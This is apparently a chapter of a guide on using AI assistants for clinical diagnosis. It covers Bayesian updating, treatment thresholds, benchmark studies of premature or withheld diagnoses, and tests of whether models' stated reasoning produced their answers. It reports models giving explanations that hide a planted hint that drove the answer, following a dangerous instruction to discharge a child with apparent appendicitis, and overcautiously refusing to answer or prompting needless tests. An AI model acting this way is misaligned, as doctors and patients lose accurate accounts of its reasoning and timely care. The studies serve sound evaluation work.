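*MedClarify* (2026) describes an AI system that questions patients and uses part of this method. A model that produces new confidence scores at every turn tends to focus on the same few striking details, so the system stores the running probabilities separately and updates them with Bayes's theorem, which a doctor can also do on paper.

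Suppose a woman has chest pain, and her doctor puts the chance of a pulmonary embolism at 10%. The CT report then describes a possible clot in one subsegmental branch. The assistant now puts the probability at 95% and recommends blood thinners.

The doctor confirms that the scan belongs to this patient, then multiplies odds of 1 to 9 by 19.6 to get about 2.2 to 1, or 69%. Even that is probably too high, because in PIOPED II only 58% of positive scans in low-suspicion patients were right, as were only 25% of positive scans showing a clot in a subsegmental branch. She doesn't multiply these figures together, since they describe the same scans. The assistant was right to raise the probability but raised it too far, apparently because it treated a doubtful finding in a tiny vessel as a definite clot. She asks a second radiologist to read the scan and orders an ultrasound of the leg veins, which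 doesn't depend on the same images.

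## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to settle on a diagnosis

The woman with the possible clot in her lung is waiting for an ultrasound scan, and her doctor could order more tests afterward. At some point the doctor has to stop testing. If she stops too early, she may treat the wrong disease and have no reason to look for the right one. But more testing gives the disease more time to do damage, some tests may injure the patient, and each extra test adds another chance of a false positive.

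A clinician doesn't have to settle the diagnosis before she treats. How sure she needs to be depends on how much the treatment could help the patient and how much harm it could cause.

### Treating before the diagnosis is certain

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) gave doctors a rule for choosing between waiting, testing and treating. The rule builds on their 1975 description of the treatment threshold, the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good.

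Let *B* be the net benefit of treatment to a patient who has the disease, and *H* its net harm to a patient who doesn't. If the probability of disease is *P*, treatment brings an average gain of *P* × *B* and an average loss of (1 − *P*) × *H*. The two are equal when

*P* = 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*),

which is how Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the threshold.

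Suppose the conflicting results in the table of three diagnoses belonged to the 60-year-old man with the fever. They leave him with a 35% chance of endocarditis, 37% of rheumatoid arthritis and 28% of leukaemia. Suppose also that starting antibiotics today would do nine times as much good if he has endocarditis as harm if he doesn't. The threshold for antibiotics is then 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Steroids are different, because they could do serious harm if he has an infection, while arthritis can usually wait a few days. If starting them today would do only a quarter as much good as harm, their threshold is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%. (Both ratios are invented.)

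The doctor should therefore start antibiotics for the second most likely disease and withhold the steroids that would treat the most likely one. She should take new blood cultures before the first dose and keep testing. An assistant that named only the leading diagnosis would have pointed her to the wrong treatment, even if all its probabilities were correct.

Rough estimates are also good enough for this calculation unless they fall near the threshold. The decision about antibiotics is the same whether the assistant puts the probability of endocarditis at 20% or 60%.

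Thresholds differ widely between diseases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, with suspected lung cancer, where they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy. Thresholds also depend on the patient's condition. In *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, Boyles, Lynen and colleagues (2020) describe a study in which clinicians treating adults with HIV would start tuberculosis drugs in a very unstable patient at almost any probability of the disease, but in a very stable one only if the probability was above 51.4%.

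The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* make a similar distinction for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For possible septic shock, they recommend giving antimicrobial drugs immediately, ideally within an hour. For possible sepsis without shock, they suggest a short investigation, followed by the drugs within three hours if doctors still suspect an infection. They rate the certainty of the evidence for the one-hour recommendation as very low.

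Another test is worth doing for a treatment decision only if one of its possible results would change that decision. Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 paper therefore adds two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing.

Boyles and colleagues calculate the upper threshold for tuberculous meningitis, which is so deadly that they set the treatment threshold at 2%. They give a negative rapid test a likelihood ratio of 0.1. Dividing odds of 2 to 98 by 0.1 gives odds of about 0.2, or a pre-test probability of 17% (they read roughly 20% off a chart). A patient who starts above that level is still above 2% after a negative test, and so needs treatment whatever the result. The test can still be useful, for instance to detect drug resistance or to help decide whether to pursue other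 causes.

Boyles and colleagues point out that the model assumes one disease with one treatment, while a patient with suspected tuberculous meningitis could often have several other serious diseases instead. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that the model fails when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a recurrent clot, because it then counts the event twice. Patients' values also matter, so someone who fears bleeding more than another clot should have a higher threshold for blood thinners.

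### How soon models commit themselves

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, built a benchmark called MedEVM to measure whether models wait for enough evidence. It consists of 1,050 published case reports, each split into about 26 findings. The model receives ten possible diagnoses at the start and then one finding per turn. After each finding it must wait or answer, and its first answer is final.

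Each case has a sufficiency boundary, the earliest point at which the findings so far single out the correct diagnosis from the other nine. On average, it comes at the 21st finding. An answer before the boundary counts as early even if it is correct, because at least one other diagnosis is still possible.

Language models did most of the annotation. GPT-5.4 wrote nine wrong diagnoses for each case. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol then marked the boundary independently, and Feng and colleagues kept only the cases where all three chose the same finding. After a fourth model checked the results, five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds reviewed 200 cases. By majority vote, they rated 94% of them as accurately annotated, and their own placements of the boundary typically differed by about one finding.

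With reasoning modes off, the nine models answered early in 15.8% (Kimi-K2.5) to 99.1% (Qwen3-8B, a small model) of cases. When Feng and colleagues switched on reasoning in seven of them, those seven answered early in 94.1% to 99.7% of cases. The table shows four of the seven. Accuracy is the share of submitted answers that were correct.

| Model | Early, reasoning off | Early, reasoning on | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on |
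|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 99.7% | 10.9% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.7% | 99.6% | 55.4% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 94.1% | 72.9% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 97.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% |

Small errors in the boundaries can't explain these early answers. Even when Feng and colleagues accepted answers given up to two findings early, the reasoning models answered too soon in at least 85.5% of cases.

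The result is surprising because reasoning greatly improved the probability updates in the protein experiments by Filbry and colleagues. But the models in those experiments were given all the figures, whereas here they had to judge whether they had enough evidence. The instructions may also have affected the result. The models were told to wait while more than one diagnosis was possible, but also that this was "not a real clinical workup" and that they needn't wait for every finding. Whatever the cause, a doctor shouldn't assume that an assistant will be more cautious because it reasons for longer.

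Lack of knowledge was only part of the problem. When a model's early answer was wrong, Feng and colleagues showed it the findings up to the boundary in a fresh conversation. It then ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49.2% to 78.4% of those cases, depending on the model.

Some models had the opposite fault and often failed to answer at all. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the two Kimi models, with reasoning off, gave no answer in 31% to 37% of cases, even after the last finding. Claude Opus 4.8, which Feng and colleagues tested in a separate experiment, answered early in only 11.3% of cases but never answered in 59.8%. On a ward, an assistant like that might keep asking for tests after the diagnosis was clear.

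### Reordered and misleading findings

When Feng and colleagues shuffled the findings before the boundary, the outcome changed in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases, depending on the model, including cases in which the model answered in one order but not the other. Early answers explain much of the effect, since a model that stops at the fifth finding has seen different evidence in each order. When both versions of a case reached the boundary, so that the model had seen the same findings in each, the outcomes differed at most 20.6% of the time. Some of that may be general instability, since changing which letter stood for which diagnosis altered the outcome in 9.7% to 28.8% of cases.

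Misleading findings could still sway the models after the boundary. In one case, an X-ray of the womb showed contrast dye entering the bowel, which identified an abnormal channel between a fallopian tube and the intestine. Feng and colleagues then added an inflamed cervix to the case, which suggests chronic cervicitis but doesn't explain why the dye entered the bowel.

One study compared strongly and weakly misleading findings in 318 cases. Adding the strong version after the boundary reduced how often models ranked the correct diagnosis first at the end of the case by 3.9 to 17.9 percentage points. Adding it early reduced this accuracy by 1.0 to 26.7 points. Some loss of confidence is reasonable because any test can be wrong, but a new finding that leaves the decisive one unexplained is a poor reason to change the leading diagnosis.

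### How far MedEVM applies to real patients

MedEVM probably overstates the harm of answering early. A real assistant can change its answer when a new result arrives, as the stronger models often did in the MINT benchmark. The sufficiency boundary also marks near certainty, and a doctor may rightly start treatment long before reaching it.

In other ways, the benchmark is easier than practice. The correct diagnosis is always on the list, so ruling out the other nine settles the case. Feng and colleagues also kept only the cases on which three models agreed exactly. This removed cases in which competent judges might disagree about when the evidence is sufficient, which are the ones where a doctor would most want help.

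The nine models are from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families, whose developers publish their weights, and none is among the strongest in use in December 2026. The rates can also vary a lot between experiments on the same cases. Kimi-K2.6 answered early in 17.0% of cases in one experiment and 49.6% in another. The study is good evidence that models often misjudge when to stop, but a hospital would have to measure how often its own assistant stops too early or too late.

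### Answering when no good answer is available

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested whether models decline to answer when they should. They removed the correct option from 495 exam questions, mixed these with 495 intact questions, and let the models abstain. They also tested the models on 861 conversations from HealthBench, which has marking criteria written by physicians, and on 191 queries that physicians designed to provoke unsafe answers.

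Each model was run once with an ordinary prompt and once with a safety prompt. For the exam questions, the safety prompt told the model to abstain unless highly confident that one option was clearly correct. For the other material, it told the model to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent, and to express uncertainty if it lacked the information for safe advice. The table shows how often each model answered inappropriately with the ordinary prompt and then with the safety prompt. The exam column covers the 250 altered questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

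| Model | Exam, correct option removed | HealthBench | Provocative queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

The safety prompt helped every model on every test, but all five still gave unsafe answers to more than half of the provocative queries. Four of the models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on the intact exam questions, while Grok 3, which improved most on the altered questions, lost more.

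The models detected danger much more reliably than missing information. On HealthBench questions that lacked necessary context, they answered too soon in 73% to 96% of low-risk cases but only 5% to 36% of urgent ones. Doctors should therefore be most alert to premature answers when a complaint is vague and seems harmless.

All five models are older than the strongest models in use in December 2026. GPT-5.4 also judged the HealthBench and provocative answers, including those it wrote, although a second model's judgements agreed fairly well with its own.

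### Two meanings of premature closure

Handler and colleagues define premature closure as "inappropriate commitment under uncertainty", which covers much more than the clinical term. In one of the provocative queries, a five-year-old had the classic signs of appendicitis, and the user asked for notes discharging the child with antibiotics. Some models identified appendicitis as the leading diagnosis and still wrote the notes. They made a dangerous error by following a bad instruction, not by settling on the wrong disease.

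In another example, a patient described recurrent hand tremors but gave little context. Grok 3 responded with a detailed differential and interim advice. Handler and colleagues present this as premature closure because the model didn't have enough information, but clinicians wouldn't call a broad differential premature closure.

Mistakes on the exam questions are more like the clinical error. In the rheumatology study by Madrid-García and colleagues, a model sometimes chose the best of the remaining options, which doesn't allow for the possibility that the answer is not on the list.

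In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide premature closure into two faults: too much confidence in a wrong diagnosis, and poor judgement about when to ask, abstain or call for help. A model that gives a diagnosis despite having little confidence in it can have the second fault without the first, and better confidence figures wouldn't fix that. Hu and colleagues suggest testing models on pairs of cases, one with enough information and one without.

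### Tests that models never requested

An assistant can also stop too early by failing to request a test. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, from the first outpatient visit to planning the definitive treatment, and the models had to request each piece of information. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall.

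The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds, but only 26% in the third. Several requested just one or two items in that round before giving a diagnosis, so they never received the genetic results needed to choose a treatment. Models that obtained more information generally scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. This doesn't prove that requesting more information would improve a particular model's score, because better models may be better at selecting what to request.

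Of 307 diagnoses that were correct in the first round, 156 were no longer fully correct in the third. The models had mostly kept the right broad disease, such as acute myeloid leukaemia, but the answer key now required details such as the genetic subtype. Readers would have found little sign of this in the models' written reasoning, which averaged 8.2 out of 10 on a version of the Revised-IDEA scale in the 17 models that showed it in full.

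### Patients with more than one disease

The patients in CLIMB, the benchmark by Kesmen and colleagues, have one to four conditions. By design, three quarters of them have more than one, so a single diagnosis is wrong for these patients, although many other benchmarks would give full credit for naming one of the diseases.

None of the six models identified the exact set of conditions in more than 10% of interviews. In one of CLIMB's two collections of cases, GPT-5.6 succeeded in 27% of interviews with patients who had one condition, 6% with two, and none with three or four. Missing information was only part of the reason, because even with the full record GPT-5.6 identified the exact set in 11% of cases in that collection, while a simple statistical program did so in between 79% and 99%. The patients are artificial, so these rates may not apply to real ones.

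Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. When Kesmen and colleagues made GPT-5.6 continue to twenty questions, it found an average of only 1.4 correct diagnoses in patients with three conditions. The extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses.

A doctor who keeps asking "anything else?" may therefore get a list of false leads. Asking which findings the leading diagnosis doesn't explain is probably better. In an experiment on patients with two conditions, GPT-5.6 found the second condition 51% of the time when the opening symptoms also pointed to it, compared with 37% when they pointed only to the first.

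### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to delay the answer. Feng and colleagues took cases that a model had answered early, blocked every answer before the sufficiency boundary, and removed the blocked answers from the conversation. Accuracy in these cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points, though the answer changed from right to wrong in 1.9% to 6.2% of them.

But this method relied on knowing where the boundary was, which no doctor does. It also meant waiting, on average, for more than four fifths of the findings. Always waiting that long would delay treatment for many patients and add tests that some of them don't need. A time limit, such as the three hours in the sepsis guidelines, at least caps the delay.

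A more practical remedy is to have one step propose a diagnosis and another decide whether to submit it. Feng and colleagues built such a system, EVD-Harness, which works as follows:

1. The model receives all the findings so far, along with reference pages on how to tell similar diseases apart. It proposes a diagnosis or waits.
2. In a separate conversation, the same model reviews the proposal. It must quote the findings that favour this diagnosis over the others and name any missing information that could change the choice.
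3. Software checks that each quotation appears word for word in the patient's record.
4. The system submits the diagnosis only if the reviewer accepts it and the quotations are genuine. Otherwise it waits for the next finding.

The table compares each model working alone with the same model in EVD-Harness. Cases without an answer count as wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Early answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
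| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% → 62.9% | 36.0% → 14.4% | 16.4% → 6.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9% → 75.6% | 50.2% → 14.9% | 2.7% → 2.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 60.2% → 78.0% | 49.6% → 20.4% | 5.3% → 2.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.9% → 68.4% | 22.3% → 17.8% | 39.3% → 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2% → 85.3% | 11.3% → 10.9% | 59.8% → 8.4% |

The gains range from 12.0 to 51.1 points. The largest was Claude Opus 4.8's, but it is little evidence that checking evidence helps, because the model improved mainly by beginning to answer. In a test on 200 cases, its accuracy rose from 37.5% to 75.0% when Feng and colleagues only shortened the record of its earlier actions and used the system's response format, without reference pages or a reviewer. With the complete system, its accuracy reached 86.5%. Across the five models, removing the reviewer from the complete system lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 9.0 points, and removing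 the reference pages lowered it by 9.0 to 14.5.

The reviewer can also block correct answers. On a set of questions that supplied all the information at once, every model did better without the reviewer, by 2.2 to 7.8 points. The quotation check confirms only that a finding is in the record, not that it supports the diagnosis. In MedEVM, waiting has no downside because the next finding arrives automatically, but in a hospital it can mean another blood sample, scan or night in bed.

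In an ordinary conversation, a doctor can easily require the assistant to argue for alternative diagnoses, as MAI-DxO does with its Dr. Challenger. Some indirect evidence suggests that comparisons help. When Feng and colleagues reorganised the same reference pages to show which findings separate each pair of diagnoses, accuracy rose by 4.0 to 6.0 points. Considering more alternatives can lead to over-testing, because every added disease can seem to call for a test. The doctor can reduce that risk by asking which finding supports each alternative and which test result would change the treatment.

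One line in the prompt is enough to make an assistant withhold a diagnosis, but this can leave the doctor with nothing to act on. The safety prompt for the exam questions included the statement that it is "always safer to withhold judgment than to guess". That is wrong for a patient in septic shock, who may die if treatment waits for certainty. An assistant that withholds a diagnosis should identify what information is missing, how to get it, and whether any treatment should start in the meantime.

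### A checklist before closing

This checklist combines the treatment threshold with safeguards against the errors described above. It has not had a trial of its own.

1. Decide on treatment separately from the diagnosis. If a dangerous disease is already above its treatment threshold, start treatment and keep investigating. Take any samples that the treatment could spoil first.
2. List the findings that the leading diagnosis doesn't explain. For each one, consider an error, a second disease and a disease that isn't on the list.
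3. Name the strongest alternative and the finding that counts against it. If there is no such finding, the alternative is still open.
4. Check that the results include the test that would confirm the disease, and any test for a subtype that determines the treatment. A pending result doesn't count.
5. For each further test, write down which result would change what you do. If none would, leave the test out.
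6. Give the assistant all the findings in a new conversation and ask whether they are sufficient, with "not yet" as an acceptable answer. If it asks for more, apply step 5 to its request. If it says they are sufficient, you still need steps 2 to 4.
7. Record the result as a working diagnosis, together with the alternatives that remain and what would make you reconsider. For the man with the fever, that might be: "Probable endocarditis, on antibiotics. Leukaemia not excluded. Review if the fever persists after the agreed date or the heart scan is normal."

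## Checking whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

An assistant that recommends settling on a diagnosis usually gives its reasons. For the man with the fever, it might write that endocarditis is most likely because he has a murmur and bacteria grew in every culture bottle. A good doctor would give the same reasons, but a language model can write a good argument for an answer that came from something else. The text alone therefore doesn't show that the murmur and the cultures led the assistant to endocarditis, or that it would have answered differently without them.

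### Plausible, correct and faithful

An explanation is plausible if an expert finds it convincing, correct if its statements about medicine and the patient are true, and faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

Suppose the man's referral letter said "probable endocarditis", and those words alone decided the assistant's answer. The explanation about the murmur and the cultures would then be plausible and correct but unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but medically wrong. Some of the small models that Liao and colleagues tested favoured asthma partly because the patient had not travelled, and an explanation that gave this reason would accurately describe bad reasoning.

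Doctors who grade an explanation can judge whether it is plausible and correct, but not whether it is faithful. An unfaithful explanation can still be useful, because a doctor can look up the blood cultures it cites and decide whether the argument holds. But the doctor can't rely on it to predict what the assistant will do with the next patient, whose cultures are negative. Faithfulness also matters more broadly because explanations affect how much doctors trust advice, and some regulations require explanations.

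### How to test an explanation

To find out what an answer depends on, researchers change something and see whether the answer and the explanation change with it. They mainly use four tests:

- **Delete or reverse a finding.** Change "reports fever" to "does not report fever" and ask again. If the finding mattered, the answer or at least the explanation should change.
- **Corrupt a step of the reasoning.** Take the reasoning the model wrote, delete or alter one step, remove the answer, and let the model continue from there. If the answer depended on that step, it should often change.
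- **Remove the reasoning altogether.** Ask for the answer alone. If accuracy stays the same, the model didn't need the written reasoning to reach it.
- **Plant a hint.** Add a sentence that names one option as correct. See whether the model follows it and whether the explanation mentions it.

If deleting a finding doesn't change the leading diagnosis, the assistant may still have used it. Suppose endocarditis starts at 25% and three independent findings each have a likelihood ratio of 4 (invented figures). Together they raise the odds to 1/3 × 4 × 4 × 4, or about 21 to 1, which is a probability of 96%. Deleting any one of them still leaves odds of about 5 to 1, or 84%, so endocarditis remains the leading diagnosis. Researchers who recorded only the leading diagnosis would count all three findings as unused, although each one quadrupled the odds.

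Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning produced its answer by planting a hint that points to one option. If the model switches to that option, they know the hint caused the switch and can check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

### Hints that explanations leave out

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. When a hint pointed to a wrong option, ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. The explanations from ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude's mentioned it in 51% of cases, but mentioning the hint's influence didn't prevent the model from following it.

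This is strong evidence that a medical explanation can leave out the main cause of an answer. The hints were unusually blunt, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat "the correct answer is option B" as an instruction. But Lopez and colleagues similarly found that models given ordinary clinical notes presented the clinician's suggestions as their own analysis.

Afolabi and colleagues also asked the models to quote the part of the question behind each step of their reasoning, then deleted those quotations one at a time. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. They report that deletions helped more often than they harmed, but the harm rate covers the 86 to 92 questions that each model had answered correctly, while the help rate covers the 8 to 14 that it had got wrong. Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points, so the deletions did slightly more harm than good.

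### An audit with 30 kinds of edit

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions, using 30 edits. Of these, 17 changed the model's reasoning and 13 changed the question, for instance by negating a symptom, replacing "mild" with "severe", or changing the patient's age or sex.

In one example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide as the drug that prevents acute mountain sickness. When Xu and colleagues changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question, the model gave the same answer, and its reasoning still discussed acute mountain sickness, which the question no longer mentioned.

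The table shows the results of editing negations, severity, age and sex. The 7.6% and 16.6% figures were calculated from the published ones by subtraction.

| | Answer changed | Answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation mentioned the edit | 2.9% | 7.6% |
| Explanation did not mention the edit | 16.6% | 72.9% |

The table covers only 11 open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, but stored only their answers. Among the 11, the share with no change in either the explanation or the answer ranged from 26% to 96%.

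The 72.9% is the rate at which explanations failed to mention the edit, not the rate of wrong answers. Two clinicians checked 197 edited questions and found that 98.5% of the edits left the original answer defensible, so keeping it was usually reasonable. A second model that looked for the edit by meaning instead of by exact words gave almost the same figure, 74.3%, so paraphrasing doesn't explain the result. The result could still be explained by models taking an edit into account, such as a patient's new age, without mentioning it.

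The 16.6% is more worrying because in these cases the edit changed the answer, yet the explanation didn't mention it. The clinicians rated 75 of the changed answers and agreed that 10 were harmful. In one of those 10, editing the patient's age or sex changed the answer from apparent sepsis to a non-urgent condition.

Corrupting the reasoning changed accuracy by no more than 1.6 points in 11 of the 14 models. The models may have ignored their own reasoning, or, because they still had the question, they may have detected the corrupted step and solved the problem again, which a doctor would welcome.

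Removing the reasoning altogether also made little difference. In nine of the open models, median accuracy was 0.4 points higher without it. Stronger models may well differ, because Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning greatly improved probability updates in newer models.

Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" when it doesn't drive the answer, and "unfaithful" when it also misdescribes what did. Their audit is stronger evidence that the reasoning was decorative than that it was unfaithful.

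### Newer models and conflicting evidence

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 16 mostly newer models by removing one sentence of reasoning at a time. On 486 medical exam questions, this changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2% of the time, compared with 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 48% for Grok-4 in its reasoning mode. None of these models is among the strongest in use in December 2026, and they differ so much that a hospital can't assume its own assistant resembles any of them.

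One of their experiments tested conflicting evidence, though not in medicine. They wrote 100 short texts for each of several tasks, some with a single cue and others with conflicting cues, such as a review that praised a film's story and criticised its acting. Removing a reasoning step changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time when there was a single cue and 35% of the time when the cues conflicted. The figure rose from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B.

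The odds calculation above suggests why. Any single piece of evidence can change the answer when the evidence is nearly balanced, but none is essential when it all points the same way. If the same holds in medicine, an assistant's written reasoning may influence its answer more when the evidence conflicts, which is when doctors most need help. Nobody has yet shown this with real differential diagnoses.

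Asking for a better explanation doesn't seem to make the answer depend more on the stated reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. The model wrote longer explanations, but the share of steps that affected the answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. Asking the assistant what would change its answer isn't a good substitute for a test either, because models often mispredict how a change in the prompt will affect their answers, according to research cited in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*.

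### Why correct answers can look less faithful

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models answer 150 exam questions and list the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. The rate was 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for wrong ones, so by this measure the correct answers had less faithful explanations.

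Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them with plausible medical language. Their data on difficulty also allow a more ordinary explanation, which is that easy questions often contain several clues to the same answer, so deleting one doesn't change it. For the model MiniMax-M2.5, deletions changed the answer 3.5% of the time on easy questions and 38.2% of the time on hard ones. Models also get hard questions wrong more often, which could explain much of the difference in how often deletions changed correct and wrong answers.

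Some answers might also have changed by chance, even without a deletion. The models whose answers varied most when the same question was repeated also tended to change their answers more often after a deletion. A fairer test would compare the effects of deleting cited and uncited findings in questions of equal difficulty.

In the published example, GPT-4o-mini considered a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed great vessel. Three of the five concepts it cited passed the test, but two of those three were DiGeorge syndrome and an underactive parathyroid gland. These are the model's conclusions, not findings in the case as printed, so it is unclear what Bolla and colleagues deleted to test them.

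They also warn against trusting agreement between models. Pairs of models chose the same answer 81.2% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. However, when a single model was asked the same question repeatedly, its responses shared only 3% to 14% of their concepts. Much of the difference in cited concepts may therefore come from different wording for the same idea.

The study used GPT-4o-mini and five open models, all much less capable than today's best models. It gives good reason not to treat a correct answer as proof that the explanation is faithful, but only weak evidence that correct answers have worse explanations.

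### Similar patients, dissimilar explanations

Experienced doctors are thought to approach similar cases in similar ways, using a mental pattern of which findings matter and which diseases to compare. Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, looked for such patterns in 750 explanations that five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote for 50 difficult published cases. GPT-5.4 converted each explanation into a diagram of findings, diagnoses and the links between them. A formula then scored the similarity between two diagrams from 0 to 1.

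Diagrams of clinically similar cases scored 0.475 on average, compared with 0.472 for dissimilar cases. At face value, the models showed almost no consistent approach to related diseases. Prompting them to test their leading diagnosis against alternatives produced more comparisons within each explanation but no more consistency between cases.

The score reflects little of the clinical content, though. About 89% of it came from the general form of the diagrams and only 0.3% from shared findings and diagnoses. When Patel scored content alone, similar cases overlapped more than dissimilar ones, but both figures were tiny (0.0021 and 0.0006). Even two diagrams of the same explanation scored only 0.43 on content. Patel also had no doctors' explanations for comparison, and doctors might score just as low on such unusual cases. Patel accepts that the models could have a stable approach that this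 method can't detect.

### When the diagnosis and the reasoning agree

Bassett and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion from their study of hospital patients in Johannesburg. AI judges scored the diagnosis and the clinical reasoning in 3,033 model responses, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The two scores had a correlation of 0.85 and never differed by three points or more, which the researchers say "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis".

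A high correlation between good reasoning and correct diagnoses doesn't show that the reasoning produced the diagnoses. If a model reasons from the findings to the diagnosis, good reasoning will usually accompany a correct diagnosis. The same is true if the model recognises the disease from a familiar pattern and then writes the textbook argument for it. When it picks the wrong disease, it will argue for the wrong disease. Both accounts predict a high correlation, so observing one gives a likelihood ratio close to 1 between them. The correlation is evidence only against the possibility that the model's explanations have little to do with its diagnoses.

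The scoring may also have inflated the correlation, because the same three AI judges gave both scores. The paper defines the reasoning score as the match with the specialists' reasoning, but elsewhere says that the judges didn't have that reasoning. If they didn't, they had little except the diagnosis to judge the AI's reasoning by.

The same study accidentally provides better evidence. Bassett and colleagues first gave the models radiology reports at a resolution too low for any human to read, then repeated the test with readable reports. Six of the seven models compared scored higher the second time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most, at 0.37 points. This was in effect a deletion test on real patients' records, and it shows that most of the models used the reports, but not whether their explanations described that use accurately.

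The evidence-use audit by Liao and colleagues removes findings from a case and measures how far each diagnosis leads its closest rival. It can therefore detect when removing a finding weakens a diagnosis without displacing it. In one case, the family history mentioned myasthenia gravis, a disease that causes muscle weakness. Deleting that history sharply reduced the diagnosis's lead in Qwen2.5-7B, but myasthenia gravis still ranked first. In BioMistral-7B, the same deletion put another diagnosis first.

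Across three sets of cases, 46% to 52% of the measured effects came from findings that favoured rival diagnoses or partly cancelled one another, so even these small models responded to conflicting evidence.

### Looking inside the model

Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that is now old, handled a case of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes how the researchers broke the activity down into features, which are patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, then graphed which features activated which others between the question and the answer.

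The graph connected the patient's symptoms to preeclampsia, and features for rival diagnoses were also active. This is early evidence that a model can represent several candidate diagnoses internally instead of just producing their names. But each graph describes a single answer, so it is a reason to trust the model only on similar diagnoses in similar cases.

Later work has found medical concepts in other models. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Hyland, 2025) identified features for an enlarged heart and for fluid around the lungs in MAIRA-2, a radiology model. But finding a concept in a model doesn't prove that the model uses it.

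Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, tested use as well as presence in 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They took hospital discharge notes that professional coders had already sorted by diagnosis and grouped them into 17 broad categories, such as diseases of the circulation. The method then had three steps:

1. Average the model's features over the notes in one category, and subtract the average over all the other notes. The difference gives a direction in the model's internal activity that represents the category.
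2. Check on new notes whether the features can identify the category. The best single feature did so fairly well to very well, with an area under the curve between 0.70 and 0.92.
3. Push the model's activity along that direction while it works, and see whether its answer changes.

The push influenced the models' answers. In a simulation of realistic use, it also added 1.1 to 2.3 correct diagnoses per 100 cases for the Qwen models.

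The categories are too broad for most differentials. Endocarditis, leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis happen to be in three different categories, so the method might help to follow the case of the man with the fever. But it couldn't distinguish endocarditis from heart failure, which is in the same category.

Checking an explanation would also require comparing the model's internal activity with its stated reasons. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, last revised in October 2026, found no clinical study that had measured the difference between the two. Even if such a study is published, a doctor using a commercial assistant usually can't see its internal activity and can only test it from outside.

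### A check that takes two minutes

The simplest outside test is to change the result the diagnosis depends on and ask again in a new conversation. MamaBench, described in *A rubric landscape*, applies this idea to 217 pairs of maternal and child health cases. The cases in each pair differ in one finding that changes the correct diagnosis.

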